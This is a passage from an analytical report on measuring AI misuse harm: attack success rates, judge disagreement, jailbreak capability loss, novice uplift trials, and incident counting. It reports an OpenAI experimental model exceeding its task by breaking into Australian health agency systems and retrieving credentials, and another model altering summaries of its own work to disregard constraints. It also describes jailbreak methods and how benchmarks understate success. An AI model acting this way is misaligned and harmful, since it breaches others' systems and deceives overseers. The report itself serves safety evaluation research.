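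Recorded harm is a much less reliable guide to harm that has not been discovered. Anthropic can observe how people use Claude, but it cannot see what they do with models they download. Goldstein and Sastry warn of selection effects when people try to keep their behaviour secret, so the attackers in the records may be the careless ones. Developers also rarely publish how much harmless use there is alongside the cases they report, and it is often unclear whether the harm would have happened without the model.

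A safeguard that stops an attack leaves no harm to count, so a low count can mean that the safeguard works, that few people tried, or that nobody noticed the harm. A disaster that has never happened has a count of zero, however likely it is. Carlini works on jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon, though he is not sure that models will ever be capable of giving such help. A research programme based only on recorded harm would have no reason to fund that work until someone had used a model to make such a weapon.

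## Do attack success rates measure harm consistently?

Attack success rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing. Two research teams may both report a rate of 40% even though one counted every reply without an apology and the other counted only detailed instructions. Chouldechova and colleagues examine when such rates can be validly compared and argue that many published comparisons are invalid. Their objection to the rates does not extend to red teaming itself, since a single working jailbreak still shows that a safeguard can fail.

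### What a rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues draw a comparison with medical trials. If 65% of trial patients survive on a new drug and 40% on the old one, doctors treat those figures as estimates for patients in general. An attack success rate is likewise an estimate, based on a few hundred requests, of how likely an attack is to succeed across all the cases that researchers care about. Three choices define that probability:

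- The success criterion is the rule for which responses count as a failure, applied without mistakes.
- The distribution of goals is the range of harmful things attackers ask for, and how common each one is.
- The conditions are what the attacker knows and can do.

Researchers must also decide how to combine several tries at one request into a single result. In practice, they use a judge as a proxy for the criterion and a list of requests as a proxy for the distribution of goals.

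Comparing two attack success rates requires conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. For example, two-year survival on one drug and three-year survival on another are not worth comparing, however many patients take part. Measurement validity means that each test accurately measures the probability researchers want to know.

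### One try or many

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incoherence comes from a 2023 comparison by Yangsibo Huang and co-authors, who reported a success rate of 89% for their attack and 31% for GCG, an older method for generating jailbreak strings. Their attack varies the settings that control how a model picks its words. For each request, they collected eight responses at each of 49 settings, 392 in total, and a scoring program chose the most promising one. For GCG they collected only one response per request. The 89% is therefore close to the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses was harmful, while the 31% is the share for which the single response was harmful.

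If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries (1 − 0.99^50) and a 98% chance in 392 tries, even though its chance on each try stays at 1%.

Retrying an unmodified request can achieve much of what a jailbreak does. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, and collected 50 responses to each at a setting that makes word choice very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was judged harmful. In an earlier study by Junjie Chu and co-authors, the best of 17 jailbreaks had a success rate of 88% on the same model, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but a new jailbreak that gets 50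 tries per request should at least succeed more often than 50 tries of the unmodified request.

A success rate measured on one try is also a poor predictor of the success rate after many tries. In this invented example, two models receive the same 100 requests.

| | Success rate with one try | Success rate with 50 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Model C always answers 20 of the requests and never answers the other 80 | 20% | 20% |
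| Model D answers every request one time in five | 20% | almost 100% |

Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this in real models. At most settings, more randomness left the one-try success rate at around 20% but raised the rate over 49 tries, because more requests had a small chance of success instead of none. The one-try rate fits an attacker whose account the developer suspends quickly, and the many-try rate fits one who can keep asking.

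Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show that the number of tries allowed can reverse how two attacks rank. They tested eight attacks on three small models. On one of these models, Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewords a request succeeded on 64% of requests, using up to 25 responses per request. DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of science fiction, succeeded on 32% with one response per request. When both were limited to five responses per request, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewording fell to 16%. They also cut the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, so the limit on responses may not explain the whole reversal.

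Nguyen and colleagues also sent 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2, 100 times each. On a single try, none of their three judges counted a success on any of the 50. After 100 tries, the success rate was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on the judge, and an informal manual check found about 42%. They suggest that safety training may make harmful answers rare without ruling them out. That is plausible for this old model, but more tries also give the judge more chances to be wrong. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses will flag at least one in a batch of 100 about 63% of the time, if its mistakes are independent.

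### Requests that test something else

The 160 requests from Chu and co-authors also have a measurement validity problem. Each was supposed to break the usage policy of a large AI company, and even without a jailbreak the models complied with 31% to 52% of them. But the list includes questions about how to use adult dating apps and how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Chouldechova and colleagues judge that only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, while seven are borderline and two are clearly allowed. Several are only questions about whether the model can do something. Chu and co-authors had concluded from success rates above 80% in this category that OpenAI's models were breaking an explicit ban. The harmless requests also make it easier to reach the 83% success rate from plain retrying.

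A list can also make models look safer than they are. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) argue that AdvBench and HarmBench, two of the most widely used lists, rely on alarming phrases such as "steal confidential information" and "without getting caught". People who want to hide their purpose rarely use such phrases. Across ten models, the original requests succeeded 3.86% of the time on AdvBench and 10.55% on HarmBench. When Golchin and Wetter had a language model remove the alarming language but keep the harmful aim, the rates rose to 87.54% and 79.10%.

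The wording alone probably doesn't explain a jump of that size. The rewriting also moved some requests into fictional settings, which is a familiar jailbreak. The criterion changed from whether an answer was unsafe to whether it was both unsafe and practical in the real world, according to a language model. Still, the result is good evidence that a low score on these lists does not show that a model recognises harmful aims. The spies who used Claude Code in 2025 presented their work as security testing, which is much closer to the rewritten requests than to the originals.

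More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests are nearly identical to another request on the list, and Golchin and Wetter kept only 207 after removing close matches. A model that reliably refuses one common request therefore gets credit for it many times.

Attack success rates are also hard to compare between types of harm because nobody has checked whether the requests are equally difficult. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate exam in another. This is a reason for caution about FAR.AI's finding that Grok and Gemini resisted attacks better on biology than on chemistry. Comparing two models on the same chemistry requests avoids this problem.

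### Eight judges and one set of responses

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming language models to study how researchers decide what is harmful. Of these, 66 reported an attack success rate. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the rest borrowed a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the judge model. One judge prompt from these papers has a model rate how harmful a text is from 1 to 5, with almost no guidance on what that means.

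They then ran eight judges from this literature on the same set of responses, which covered all 520 AdvBench requests, two attacks, and two Meta models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The first author read the 1,040 responses to one attack, GCG, without seeing the judges' verdicts, and labelled 48 as successes.

| Judge | Success rate, Llama 2 | Success rate, Llama 3 | Labelled successes missed | Other responses flagged |
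|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, rating scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, rating scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 |
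| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

The attack success rates range from 1.9% to 7.7%, and both extremes come from the same 520 Llama 3 responses. Llama 2 appears more vulnerable than Llama 3 under the HarmBench classifier, but less vulnerable under OpenAI Moderation. The human labels show little difference between the two models, and their rates are within about a percentage point of each other under the other six judges.

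The two judges that disagreed made different errors. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 labelled successes on Llama 3, and 14 of those were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation, which looks at a response without the request, flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that were not labelled successes. The phrase search identified 32 of those as refusals, mostly to requests about bombs or other weapons, so OpenAI Moderation was apparently reacting to the mention of a bomb even when the response refused to help build one.

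Only the OpenAI Moderation gap remained statistically significant after Wan and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, and that gap came mostly from plain mistakes. A significance test accounts for chance variation but doesn't detect errors that a judge makes consistently.

An attack success rate can also be correct overall when individual labels are wrong. When GPT-4o rated responses on a five-point scale without criteria, it missed 16 successes, a third of the total, and wrongly counted 16 other responses as successes. Its overall rate of 4.6% therefore matched the human labels exactly. That rate counts any score of 3 or more as a success. Counting only scores of 5, as some papers do, gives a rate of 1.3% from the same ratings.

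All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, including 918 that they all judged to be failed attacks. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses labelled as successes. The judges were therefore much less consistent about successful attacks, which matter most, than about failed ones.

Large differences between attacks remained when the judge changed. The other attack, which alters the model's internals so that it stops refusing, had a far higher success rate than GCG under all eight judges. Its rate ranged from 66% to 97%, depending on the judge and model.

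Wan and colleagues' percentages don't carry over to current models. The experiment tested two old models with a weaker version of GCG than the original, and all the requests were in English and came from one repetitive list. A single annotator wrote the labelling rule and labelled the responses, and someone else might have labelled some of them differently. The experiment is much better evidence that judges can disagree than of how much they usually disagree.

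Scoring methods disagreed far more in Nguyen and colleagues' tests. One attack translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and translates the answers back. A search for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of cases as successes, the highest rate of the eight attacks. A language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were counted only 2.7%, the lowest rate. When Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the responses from Vicuna, they found that 31 had only translated the request. On another attack, DeepInception, the scoring model was more lenient than a separate classifier, counting 56 of 150 cases as successes when the classifier counted none.

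### Why using one judge is not enough

The obvious remedy is to use the same judge for every model. Chouldechova and colleagues show that this can still give a false ranking. If α is the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge catches, and f the share of failures that it wrongly flags, then the expected measured rate is

m = tα + f(1 − α)

In their example, two models have the same true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if, for instance, the judge catches 90% of successful attacks on the first model and wrongly flags 30% of failed ones, but catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% for the second. The second model then looks clearly safer, although only the kind of mistakes the judge makes differs.

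An earlier research team noticed that Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of responding safely, which their judges often misclassified as harmful. This rarely happened with other models.

The judge's mistakes can also vary with the attack. Some jailbreaks add strings of nonsense that may cause a model to ramble, and common judges are prone to mistake rambling for compliance. This affects the MLCommons Resilience Gap, the fall in a model's safety score under attack. The same judge scores responses with and without the attack, but part of the gap could still come from that judge making more mistakes on responses to attacks.

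### Complying with a request and causing harm

Some of the disagreement is about what should count as a successful attack. Wan and colleagues separate instruction compliance, which is whether the model did what the user asked, from harmful consequence, which is whether the result could plausibly hurt anyone. Researchers often merge the two. In one of their examples, a user asks for fake news and the model writes an obvious joke about a Tesla that runs on pizza. The model has more or less complied, but it is hard to see whom the joke would harm. A phrase search counts it as a success, although a reader who cares about consequences would not.

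Wan and colleagues' labels use two standards for a successful attack. For severe requests, such as those about weapons or hacking, the annotator counted a response as a success if it offered steps towards the goal, even if the steps would not work. For milder requests, such as those for fake news or insults, the content had to be capable of causing harm. This is a sensible compromise, but the resulting percentage combines successes judged by different standards.

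Judging consequences also takes knowledge that a reader may lack. Wan and colleagues note that a programmer can tell whether code would run, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country.

Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, try to supply that knowledge automatically. Their judge splits an answer into steps, searches the web to check each one, and assesses whether their order is workable. A language model then scores how well someone could follow the whole procedure.

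They tried it on 154 answers from models that had chosen to respond dishonestly, with text that looked harmful but contained deliberate errors. Five other judging methods accepted between 57% and 96% of these answers as successful jailbreaks. The new method accepted 42.2%, which is better but still a lot. (Nobody checked each answer to confirm that it was wrong.)

Wu and colleagues also rechecked multi-step answers labelled as successes in four existing datasets. Their method rejected 51.0%, 34.7% and 22.1% of the answers in three of the datasets and none in the fourth. No independent expert judged which labels were correct, so these figures measure only disagreement with the original labels. But they suggest that some published success rates include many answers that would not work.

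### How far better judges help

A defender of attack success rates can reply that most of these problems come from poor judges and vague definitions, which researchers can improve. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) provides evidence for this. It compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. The best, JADES, breaks a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other, and wrongly counted 5.8% and 3.9% of failed attacks as successes. Judges that gave a single overall verdict generally did worse. JADES's developers created one of the two sets, which may have favoured it, but it also came first on the set that a rival team created.

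Researchers can also correct for a judge's remaining errors. If they label a sample of responses from each model by hand, they can estimate t and f and rearrange the formula above:

α = (m − f) / (t − f)

In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, this turns both 60% and 46% back into 50%. Wan and colleagues also recommend easier steps, which are stating the criterion, reporting the judge's prompt, version and cutoff, and checking whether a conclusion holds under more than one judge. Stating the number of tries would address the problem of comparing one response with 392.

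These repairs work less well when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose that 1% of attacks on a model succeed, and that a judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 3.9% of failed attacks. The measured rate will be about 4.8%, and about four out of five counted successes will be false. The correction still works in principle, but a labelled sample of 500 responses would contain only about five real successes, too few for a good estimate of t, the share of successes the judge catches.

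It is also unclear which judge is best. Mu found that JADES agreed with human labels slightly more often than StrongREJECT, a rubric for scoring answers. Wu and colleagues, using part of the same data, found that StrongREJECT agreed with human labels 92.0% of the time and JADES 81.3%. They ran the judges on a different language model and left out partly successful answers, and either choice could explain the opposite result. StrongREJECT also accepted 95.5% of the deliberately dishonest answers, more than any other method they tried. Agreement with human readers is therefore weak evidence that a judge can spot instructions that do not work.

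Even with a better judge, researchers still have to choose what counts as a successful attack. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats a wrong answer about making a chemical weapon as a failed attack, although the model should have refused to answer. For such topics, they suggest counting every non-refusal as a safeguard failure. That rule is reasonable for testing a safeguard, but it gives a different number from a test of whether the answer works, and an average of the two would be hard to interpret.

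A judge also cannot correct a list of requests that doesn't resemble what attackers ask for, and learning what they ask for requires evidence from real use. Even a perfect judge would count a fake hotel review and a working piece of malware once each, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that a high score "is not evidence of realized harm".

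## Do harmful answers make harm more likely?

A person can do harm with a model's instructions only if the instructions work and the person manages to follow them. Researchers have tested both conditions, mostly with harmless substitutes for the harmful tasks.

### Scoring an answer for its usefulness

An early jailbreak study claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4 by translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and it printed the beginning of what looked like bomb-making instructions. In *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) repeated the attack, read the full answers, and found that most were vacuous or incoherent.

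They therefore built a scoring method that gives credit only for information an attacker could use. A language model decides whether the answer is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is. Both ratings run from 1 to 5, and the program rescales them to run from 0 to 1. The formula is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. A refusal scores 0, and so does a rambling answer with no usable detail. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness (0.75 and 0.25 after rescaling) scores 0.5.

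Souly and colleagues compared several scoring methods with human ratings of 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, a search for refusal phrases scored answers 0.48 too high on average, while their new method scored them 0.01 too high. Part of the older methods' error arose because jailbreaks tend to make a model less competent. To isolate this effect, they applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model whose developers had trained it to drop its safety rules. Dolphin would have answered without a jailbreak, so any loss of quality had to come from the jailbreak. The jailbreaks that worked best on ordinary models tended to produce the worst answers from Dolphin. The same jailbreaks also tended to lower GPT-4o's marks on harmless exam questions.

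This is only mildly reassuring, because an attacker who used the best of the 37 jailbreaks for each request would have scored between 0.95 and 0.99 on the three ordinary models tested. But the attacker would have to recognise the best answer, which a novice may be unable to do.

A high score also doesn't show that the answer is correct. Wu and colleagues found that this method accepted nearly all of a set of deliberately dishonest answers. A high score doesn't show that the attacker gained much, either. Souly and colleagues chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that labellers could check the responses. Most of the information was therefore already easy to find.

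### The jailbreak tax

Dangerous answers are hard to check, because checking takes an expert and nobody wants to test the instructions by following them. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 to refuse questions about maths or biology, then jailbroke the models and marked their answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded maths problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, so that the model's safety training made it refuse.

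The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's accuracy that a jailbreak destroys:

tax = (B − J) / B

B is the share of questions the original model answers correctly, before anyone makes it refuse. J is the share of the jailbroken model's answers that are correct, leaving out refusals. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, originally solved 93.9% of a set of primary-school maths problems. PAIR, an attack that uses a second model to keep rewriting a request until the target complies, had a tax of 91% on these problems, so only about 8.5% of the extracted answers were correct (93.9% × 0.09).

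The eight attacks reduced the model's accuracy by very different amounts. Retraining the model to answer again barely reduced it, and neither did filling the prompt with examples of a model complying, but the most damaging attack reduced it by up to 92%. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often an attack got an answer and how good the answers were. Against Claude 3.5 Haiku, two attacks got answers in more than 99% of cases, yet jailbreaks reduced the model's accuracy by up to 26%, a loss that attack success rates don't measure.

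PAIR did terribly here but was among the most effective jailbreaks in Souly and colleagues' test. The two tests measure different things. Changing one number while rewriting a maths problem ruins the answer, whereas a request for general instructions can survive a lot of rewriting. The judge in the earlier test may also have given high marks to convincing but wrong answers. If the first explanation is the main one, the tax on maths problems overstates how much an attacker loses on open-ended requests.

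### Newer models lose less

Nikolić and colleagues found that larger versions of Llama 3.1 lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones when jailbroken. More recent evidence suggests that more capable models lose less. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using harmless biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when allowed to reason at length. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 scored higher than an older model, Sonnet 4.5, did without a jailbreak.

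Much of the difference came from jailbreaks that encode the request, which the model has to decode before it can answer. Weaker models often fail at that step. The loss was larger on questions that required reasoning than on those that required only recall. Across all the models, it was 21.8% on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needed the least.

An average over 28 jailbreaks probably still overstates the protection, because most of them do not get past the classifiers that now guard Anthropic's models. The strongest of the 28 got past the biology classifier on 92% to 100% of a small set of harmful requests, and Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its accuracy under it. A jailbreak that works against current safeguards may therefore reduce the model's accuracy very little.

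Zhu and colleagues work for Anthropic and tested only its models. They did not find a large jailbreak tax, which would have made those models look safer, so I see little reason to suspect bias in the company's favor.

It is less clear how far the result applies to longer tasks. In a preliminary test on a task that required tools, a smaller set of jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%.

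For question-and-answer use, the finding supports FAR.AI's expectation that checking answers for accuracy would change its ranking little, at least among the most capable models. It also removes a common reason for dismissing jailbreaks, the belief that jailbroken answers are poor. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on that belief when arguing that a model is safe.

### Novices in a laboratory

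A correct answer makes harm more likely only if it helps someone do something. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public test of this in biology, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to language models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without safety classifiers, so the trial shows roughly what happens without that safeguard.

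For eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a laboratory for four hours a day on five tasks that simulate the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instructions for the tasks. The main measure was the share who completed the three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%).

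Other results favoured the models. In cell culture, the easiest of the three central tasks, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models was ahead on 21 of them. But anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so a small early lead can carry through, which makes this result weaker evidence than it seems.

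After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that access to language models makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a modest reduction in the chance of success and more than a doubling.

Some of the difficulty came from the models' mistakes, since they often gave wrong answers when participants had to choose DNA fragments and reagents. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show how to do the physical work. Heavier use of the models did not predict success in cell culture, and participants with access to the models found them less helpful at the end than near the beginning.

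### Why 5.2% against 6.6% does not mean zero effect

With so few people finishing, two or three more successes in either group would have changed the picture. A standard approximation gives the number of people a trial needs in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a rise from 5% to 10%, the calculation is 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 people per group.

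| Rise in success rate | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | about 430 |
| 55.3% to 68.8% (the cell culture result) | about 200 |
| 18.8% to 40.4% (what the planners expected) | about 66 |
| 5% to 25% | about 46 |

Hong and colleagues tested only for an improvement, which lowers the first figure to about 340, still more than four times the size of their groups. They had planned for far higher success rates, and biology experts and skilled forecasters had also been too optimistic. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial with success rates this low had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

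The trial would very probably have detected a large effect, such as a model raising the success rate from 5% to 25%. For the central tasks, the 95% range for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which excludes the fivefold gain that Vaccaro and colleagues use as their example of a worrying effect. It does not exclude a doubling, which would matter a great deal if the final outcome were a pandemic.

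Those limits apply to novices using mid-2025 models in a laboratory that supplied the equipment and materials. Better models could widen the gap between the two groups, and having to obtain materials in secret would probably lower the success rate in both.

### Better answers on a screen

The results were very different in a trial on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology questions and design problems, with or without models of about the same generation. They report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% range from 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with models also did better than experts on three of the four question sets that experts had attempted.

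The comparison with experts may overstate how well the novices did, because the novices had ample time while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. The staff who answered most of the written questions also earned an hourly wage with no bonus for good results, so those working without a model had little reason to persist. Even allowing for that, the gain is large. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information.

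The models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them, and some of these novices apparently replaced correct answers with worse ones. A novice can pass on a correct answer in a written test, but has to keep cells alive for weeks in a laboratory. The two trials differ in too many ways to express their results as a ratio, but together they suggest that good answers improve written work much more than practical work. If so, a test that scores a written plan would exaggerate what a novice could carry out.

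### When the outcome is cheap to observe

Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 430 people per group whatever the task, but some tasks take each person far longer than others. Repeating the laboratory trial at that size would take up to 135,000 hours of participants' time (860 people for 156 hours each). In a phishing trial, researchers could send mock fraudulent emails, half of them written with a model's help, and count who clicks. Each recipient would spend a minute or two. Someone who clicks has not necessarily given anything away, so a better trial would also count how many people entered a password.

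Donations are closer to a real loss because participants give up money. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, paid participants a £1 bonus and let them give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, each participant had a text conversation, either about donating, with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser, or about an unrelated subject. Compared with the unrelated conversation, the fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the model by 21.3 pence.

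This study compares a model with human fundraisers, whereas a direct measure of uplift would compare fundraisers with and without the model. The result is close to a measure of uplift for an organisation that could replace its fundraisers with the model. A fraudster might gain even more, because one person can run many automated conversations at once. But the participants had agreed to take part in a study and were giving away a small bonus, while a fraudster has to get strangers to reply and then hand over their own savings.

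When Hackenburg and colleagues offered participants a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect from either the model or the fundraisers. Such fading matters to a charity that wants regular donors or a campaign that wants lasting changes of opinion, but it does little to reduce the harm to a fraud victim, who has already paid.

In their other experiments, on political opinions, conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell which partners had made things up. This suggests that a fraudster can succeed with false claims, whereas a chemist following false instructions will fail. A judge that checks answers for accuracy, as Wu and colleagues' does, would therefore be a good guide to dangerous recipes but a poor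 one to scams.

Refusals are also a poor guide to this kind of harm. An appeal for donations to a children's charity breaks no rule, and a fake charity could use almost the same words.

### Hacking with and without a model

Hacking trials fall between the laboratory and the donation study, because the task takes skill but a computer can check whether the attack worked. Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes an early trial with 62 employees, half of them security experts. Each spent an hour on a hacking challenge with a search engine, then an hour on a different challenge with a search engine and the model Llama 3 405B. Everyone worked without the model first, so an improvement in the second hour could have come from practice or an easier challenge.

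Random assignment avoids that problem. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned a randomised trial from RAND, which ran it with 157 participants between September 2025 and January 2026. The aim, according to RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, was to learn how much AI helps attackers below expert level. A follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), reports that participants generally struggled even with AI and that the uplift from AI was not statistically significant. Almost nobody with AI completed the harder challenges, so, as in the biology trial, it is hard to tell a small effect from none.

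The follow-up reached a very different conclusion only months later. Sperisen and colleagues compared AI agents with humans on offensive cyber tasks and concluded that AI as of April 2026 makes these abilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 did, even to people without special expertise. This is consistent with the trial, because a novice who has to understand a model's advice and type the commands can fail at any step, while an agent carries out the steps itself. The trial measured how well people used an assistant, which matters less once the assistant can do the work.

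For the same reason, a null result from a human trial can go out of date faster in hacking than in biology, where someone still has to handle the cells. Of the three conditions Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, testing the model alone may now be the most informative for hacking.

### Where an answer predicts harm

The evidence supports different conclusions for different kinds of harm. With sexual images of real people, the image itself is most of the harm, so no trial is needed to link the two. In hacking, whether an agent will carry out an attack is becoming a better predictor of damage as agents need less help from their users. A useful next trial would repeat RAND's design with 2026 agents, add a group in which the agent works alone, and put defenders on the network. If the agent did as well alone as with a novice, a safeguard failure would matter nearly as much when the user is a novice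 as when the user is an expert.

The quality of a scam message probably predicts fraud losses fairly well, but whether a developer forbids the message does not. Researchers could test this by asking volunteers to write mock scams using the same model, with its safeguards on for half the volunteers and off for the rest. The researchers would then send the messages to people who had agreed to receive tests, and count how many gave up a dummy password. If both groups of volunteers collected passwords at the same rate, the attack success rate on scam requests would measure something that hardly affects victims.

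The link between harmful answers and actual harm is weakest in biology. Jailbroken models can give accurate answers, and novices do far better on written problems with a model than without one, but nobody has shown that a model helps them complete much more laboratory work. To test whether safeguards matter there, researchers would need three groups: one with only the internet, one with the internet and a normally protected model, and one with the internet and the same model unprotected. Only a comparison of the last two groups would show what the safeguards prevent. Hong and colleagues had no group with a normally protected model.

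Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would take about 1,300 people across the three groups. Scoring progress through the steps could reduce that number, if the researchers first checked that people who get further are also more likely to finish. Like any such trial, this one would have to stop before the attack itself.

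## Can harm from deployed systems be counted?

Trials have to stop before anyone is hurt, so evidence about actual injuries can come only from deployed systems. Incident databases and developers' misuse reports collect some of this evidence. Several problems keep their totals from measuring harm, though some of these problems have fairly good remedies.

### Four incidents or none

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model on research questions, including one about government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. While looking for the answer, the model broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) gives OpenAI's account of what its models did at the agency behind the portal and at three others.

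| Agency | What the models did |
|---|---|
| Services Australia, which runs the Medicare portal | Ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files |
| New South Wales crime statistics bureau | Queried a public tool, which returned settings, logs and other technical data |
| Victorian Department of Health | Used an exposed access key to retrieve settings and survey totals |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Downloaded apparently public statistics, and failed to bypass access controls |

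OpenAI found no evidence that the models had read anyone's medical records. The table contains no incidents if an incident must involve an injured person, and at least one if it must involve clearly unauthorised access. The Victorian case may also count as unauthorised access, depending on the agency's own access policies. If failed attempts are included, there may be four incidents.

Goldstein and Sastry point to a partial remedy from healthcare and aviation, where incident databases often record adverse events, events without harm and near misses. The failed attempts at the fourth agency would count as a near miss. The Medicare breach would be an event without harm, or a minor adverse event if the cost of repairing the portal counts. With separate categories, a database can record near misses without adding them to the number of people hurt.

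Each entry also needs a measure of severity. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists the Medicare breach alongside a breach at the energy company Origin that exposed the card and bank details of around 900,000 people. Severity ratings involve judgment, but a database can reduce confusion by publishing the facts behind each rating and re-rating old cases when its rules change.

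### How reports can double while harm per use falls

The number of reported harms is

R = N × h × d

where N is the number of uses, h the harm per use, and d the share of harms that somebody notices and reports. A rise in R may come from any of the three. The figures below are invented.

| | Uses | Harms per million uses | Total harms | Share reported | Reported harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 million | 10 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
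| Second year, case A | 400 million | 5 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Second year, case B | 400 million | 2 | 800 | 25% | 200 |

In both cases, reports double even though harm per use falls. In case A, total harm doubles because people use the model four times as much. In case B, total harm falls, but people get better at noticing it. Anyone who sees only the reports cannot tell the two cases apart.

Publishing the total number of cases (N) would help, but developers' incident reports seldom include it. In September 2026, OpenAI described an unreleased model that had altered summaries of its own work to disregard its normal constraints. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports 27 such edits but not how many summaries the model wrote. OpenAI warned that its reports should not be taken to reflect how often misalignment (behaviour that its developers did not intend) occurs.

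The incident rate also depends on the units used. OpenAI has reviewed billions of agent runs and notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. A hundred incidents in a billion runs would be a rate of one in ten million, but this could be misleadingly low, because many of those runs may have had no way of reaching an outside system and a single organisation may have been the target of many runs. For agents, it would be more informative to divide the number of incidents by the number of runs with internet access, and to report the number of affected organisations separately.

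### Prevalence sampling

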